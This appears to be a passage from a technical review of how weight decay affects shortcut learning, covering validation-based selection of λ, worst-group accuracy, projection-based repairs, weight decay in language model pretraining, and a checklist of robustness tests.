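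Weight decay also affects how easily a network learns from new data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that language models with up to 4 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when pretrained with a λ above the usual 0.1. The tasks included reasoning, language understanding and avoiding harmful answers. A model that adapts more easily might also pick up shortcuts in the fine-tuning data more easily, but none of the tasks had a planted shortcut to test this.

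### Choosing λ on data with the same shortcut

Most people choose λ by accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Suppose one λ produces a network that recognises 93% of birds on any background. Another λ produces a network that gets 98% right on matching backgrounds and 40% right on the others. If 95% of the validation images match, the second network scores

$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 95.1\%$$

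Validation therefore selects the network that depends on the background. It would select the other network only if more than 8.6% of the images were mismatched. Bombari and Mondelli's result for linear regression describes the same problem more generally.

In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Waterbirds with several settings of three debiasing methods. For each method, they selected the network with the best average validation accuracy. The selected networks did no better on their worst group than networks trained the ordinary way. They call the loss from selecting this way the "price of unawareness", and measure it by dividing the best worst-group accuracy among the settings by the selected network's worst-group accuracy.

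Early stopping can go wrong in the same way. As the bird classifier learned to handle birds on the wrong background, its accuracy on images with matching backgrounds fell for a while before recovering. Stopping training when average accuracy began to fall would have kept the more biased network.

Validation accuracy can still be a useful guide when the data change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) compares networks trained on Coloured MNIST. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them all, networks with higher accuracy on data like the training data tended to have lower accuracy on data with a weaker shortcut. When the labels were clean, or training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones, the two accuracies rose together. A penalty that prevents memorisation might therefore make validation accuracy more trustworthy, though these experiments don't vary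 weight decay.

The usual solution is to choose λ by worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues note that even methods that train without group labels often need them for tuning. Choosing λ this way works poorly if the smallest group is tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with two images in a minority group, and reports that validation results considerably overestimated test results. A network that gets such images right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both right. Among twenty such networks with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly get both right.

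Choosing settings may not require group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes using a trained network to split the validation data into sets with different proportions of minority examples, then choosing the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst set. The validation data must still include examples where the shortcut fails.

Choosing by known groups can also harm groups that nobody has identified. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that there is always at least one group that, if omitted, does worse under some solution that is optimal for the remaining groups than under ordinary training, unless ordinary training was already optimal for those remaining groups.

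### When concentration makes a repair easier

Concentrating the shortcut into a few directions helps if those directions are separate from the core feature's. Researchers then have fewer directions to find and delete, and they need fewer examples to do it.

Gourabathina and colleagues' method shows that a correction using only a few directions can work well. They take an ordinarily trained network and give more weight to examples where it assigns a low probability to the right answer. They find the directions in which the representations of these weighted examples vary most, then fit a correction to the readout that uses only those directions. The method uses no information about groups, yet it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. The correction should need fewer directions if weight decay has concentrated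 a shortcut, but their results don't establish this.

Concentration is harmful if the bird and background directions overlap, because deleting the background's direction also removes part of the bird's signal. Suppose the bird moves the representation along one unit vector and the background along another, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. Deleting the background's direction then leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the bird's signal, which is 80% at ρ = 0.6, 31% at ρ = 0.95 and nothing at ρ = 1.

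Weight decay eventually produces ρ = 1 in a deep linear network with one output. Such a network may look simple inside but still be impossible to repair without changing its earlier layers.

### Is heavy weight decay realistic?

Many experiments on heavy weight decay use small networks and settings uncommon in large-scale training. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argued in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024) that weight decay helps modern networks by changing how training proceeds, not by limiting what they can fit. They write in the abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften this to "seldom" in the conclusion.

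In one experiment, ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, which were then all lowered to the same small value. Networks with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with a large learning rate made fewer errors on new images. The size of the weights therefore can't explain the difference.

D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the training loss from reaching zero, so the gradients stay noisy. With a large learning rate, this noise steers the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. They support this with experiments but don't prove it. In their tests, networks with the same product of learning rate and weight decay coefficient (λ) performed similarly.

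Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have little chance to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without weight decay. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss, so neither value counts as heavy regularisation. At full numerical precision, they got the same loss curve without weight decay by adjusting the learning rate. At lower precision, weight decay also prevented training from breaking down.

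If weight decay acts like a larger learning rate, it might reduce reliance on shortcuts for the same reason that large learning rates did in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments. D'Angelo and colleagues didn't test shortcuts, so this is speculative.

Later studies disagree about the best λ for language models, mostly because it depends on how long training lasts:

- *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports no benefit from weight decay in models with a billion parameters that saw each text once. It did help when they saw the same text 96 times.
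- *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a λ of 0.5 worked better than 0.1 when training used fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) but worse in other runs.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports the lowest validation loss at λ between 0.5 and 1.0 with 20 training tokens per parameter, and at 0.1 with 140. In the longer runs, 0.3 and 1.0 gave a higher validation loss but better results after fine-tuning.
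- *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports large gains from strong weight decay when models train repeatedly on only 100 million tokens.

Heavy weight decay is therefore realistic when data are scarce, and it may become more common if developers choose λ by how well models perform after fine-tuning. At the usual λ of 0.1, there is less reason to expect concentration, because the attention matrices in the plasticity experiments were close to full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrix product that determines which words a layer connects, but hardly changed the rank of the product that determines what information the layer passes along.

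Results from toy tasks need converting from λ to the amount of decay it produces before anyone applies them to large models. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best λ for a transformer with AdamW was 5,000 times the best value for a simpler network with SGD, but the decay per step was only about 170 times as large. Ortega's AdamW networks lost 2% of each weight per step at λ = 20, compared with at most 0.006% for D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 at λ = 0.1. GPT-2 trained for over thirty times as many steps, so the difference in total decay was smaller, at about 18-fold.

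### Shortcuts in language models

Language models can depend heavily on shortcuts without unusual weight decay. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For one shortcut, Singh put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews had this formatting, accuracy on normally formatted reviews was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% without the shortcut.

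Singh fitted one linear probe for the label and another for the shortcut, and measured the absolute cosine between their weight vectors. This *entanglement* estimates the overlap ρ. For the capitals shortcut it was fairly high, roughly 0.25 to 0.35 in the later layers. A second shortcut added "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" to each review. Probes detected these tags almost perfectly, but entanglement was lower and the tags did less damage. Singh concludes that a shortcut is harmful when it lines up with the label, and that its presence alone is not enough.

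The evidence for this is mixed. In Singh's plots, a third shortcut, word overlap between two sentences, had about the same entanglement as the speaker tags, around 0.1. But the gap between Llama's accuracy with and without the shortcut's help was 30 points for the tags and 15 for word overlap. Some of the probes used only 100 examples, and a probe's weights can point in a direction the model doesn't use.

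Singh also penalised entanglement during training. For capitals and word overlap, but not for the tags, this raised accuracy when the shortcut could not help. All four reported gains are exactly 10.0 points, a surprising coincidence that makes replication important.

Another set of 2026 experiments shows that the relative strength of two features affects which one a model learns to use. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on pairs of text features that always occurred together, then tested it on texts where they conflicted. After training on Spanish code and English prose, for example, it classified texts by language instead of by whether they contained code. A single strength score for each of 37 features predicted which one the model would use in over 90% of pairs. Lying and flattery were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily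 learn to detect another feature that accompanies lies in its training data.

For linear probes, a feature's strength mostly reflected how far it moved the average activations. This fits the ridge regression example with a shortcut that is always right in training. Neither these experiments nor Singh's compared different strengths of weight decay. (Singh's λ of 0.1 sets the strength of the entanglement penalty.)

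### Checks that would justify trust

- **Change the shortcut in several ways.** Test with it absent, random, reversed and exaggerated, and report each result separately. This catches networks that do well only when the shortcut is missing or weak.
- **Choose λ by worst-group accuracy.** Use validation data with plenty of exceptions, and measure the final result on separate data. This catches settings that favour the shortcut or win by luck.
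- **Fit a new readout to biased data.** This catches a disconnected shortcut that could return when someone retrains the model.
- **Amplify what remains of the shortcut.** Compare the effect with that of directions from shuffled labels. This catches a weakened signal that the readout still uses.
- **Delete the shortcut's directions, then fit a new readout to balanced data.** If accuracy stays low, the deletion probably removed part of the core feature too.
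- **Train several networks and test the final version of each.** This catches improvements that don't last. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes small transformers that had to work out whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even. At a weight decay of 0.4, 21 runs of one model learned to do so without the shortcut, but 15 of them later returned to nearly the accuracy of the shortcut alone.
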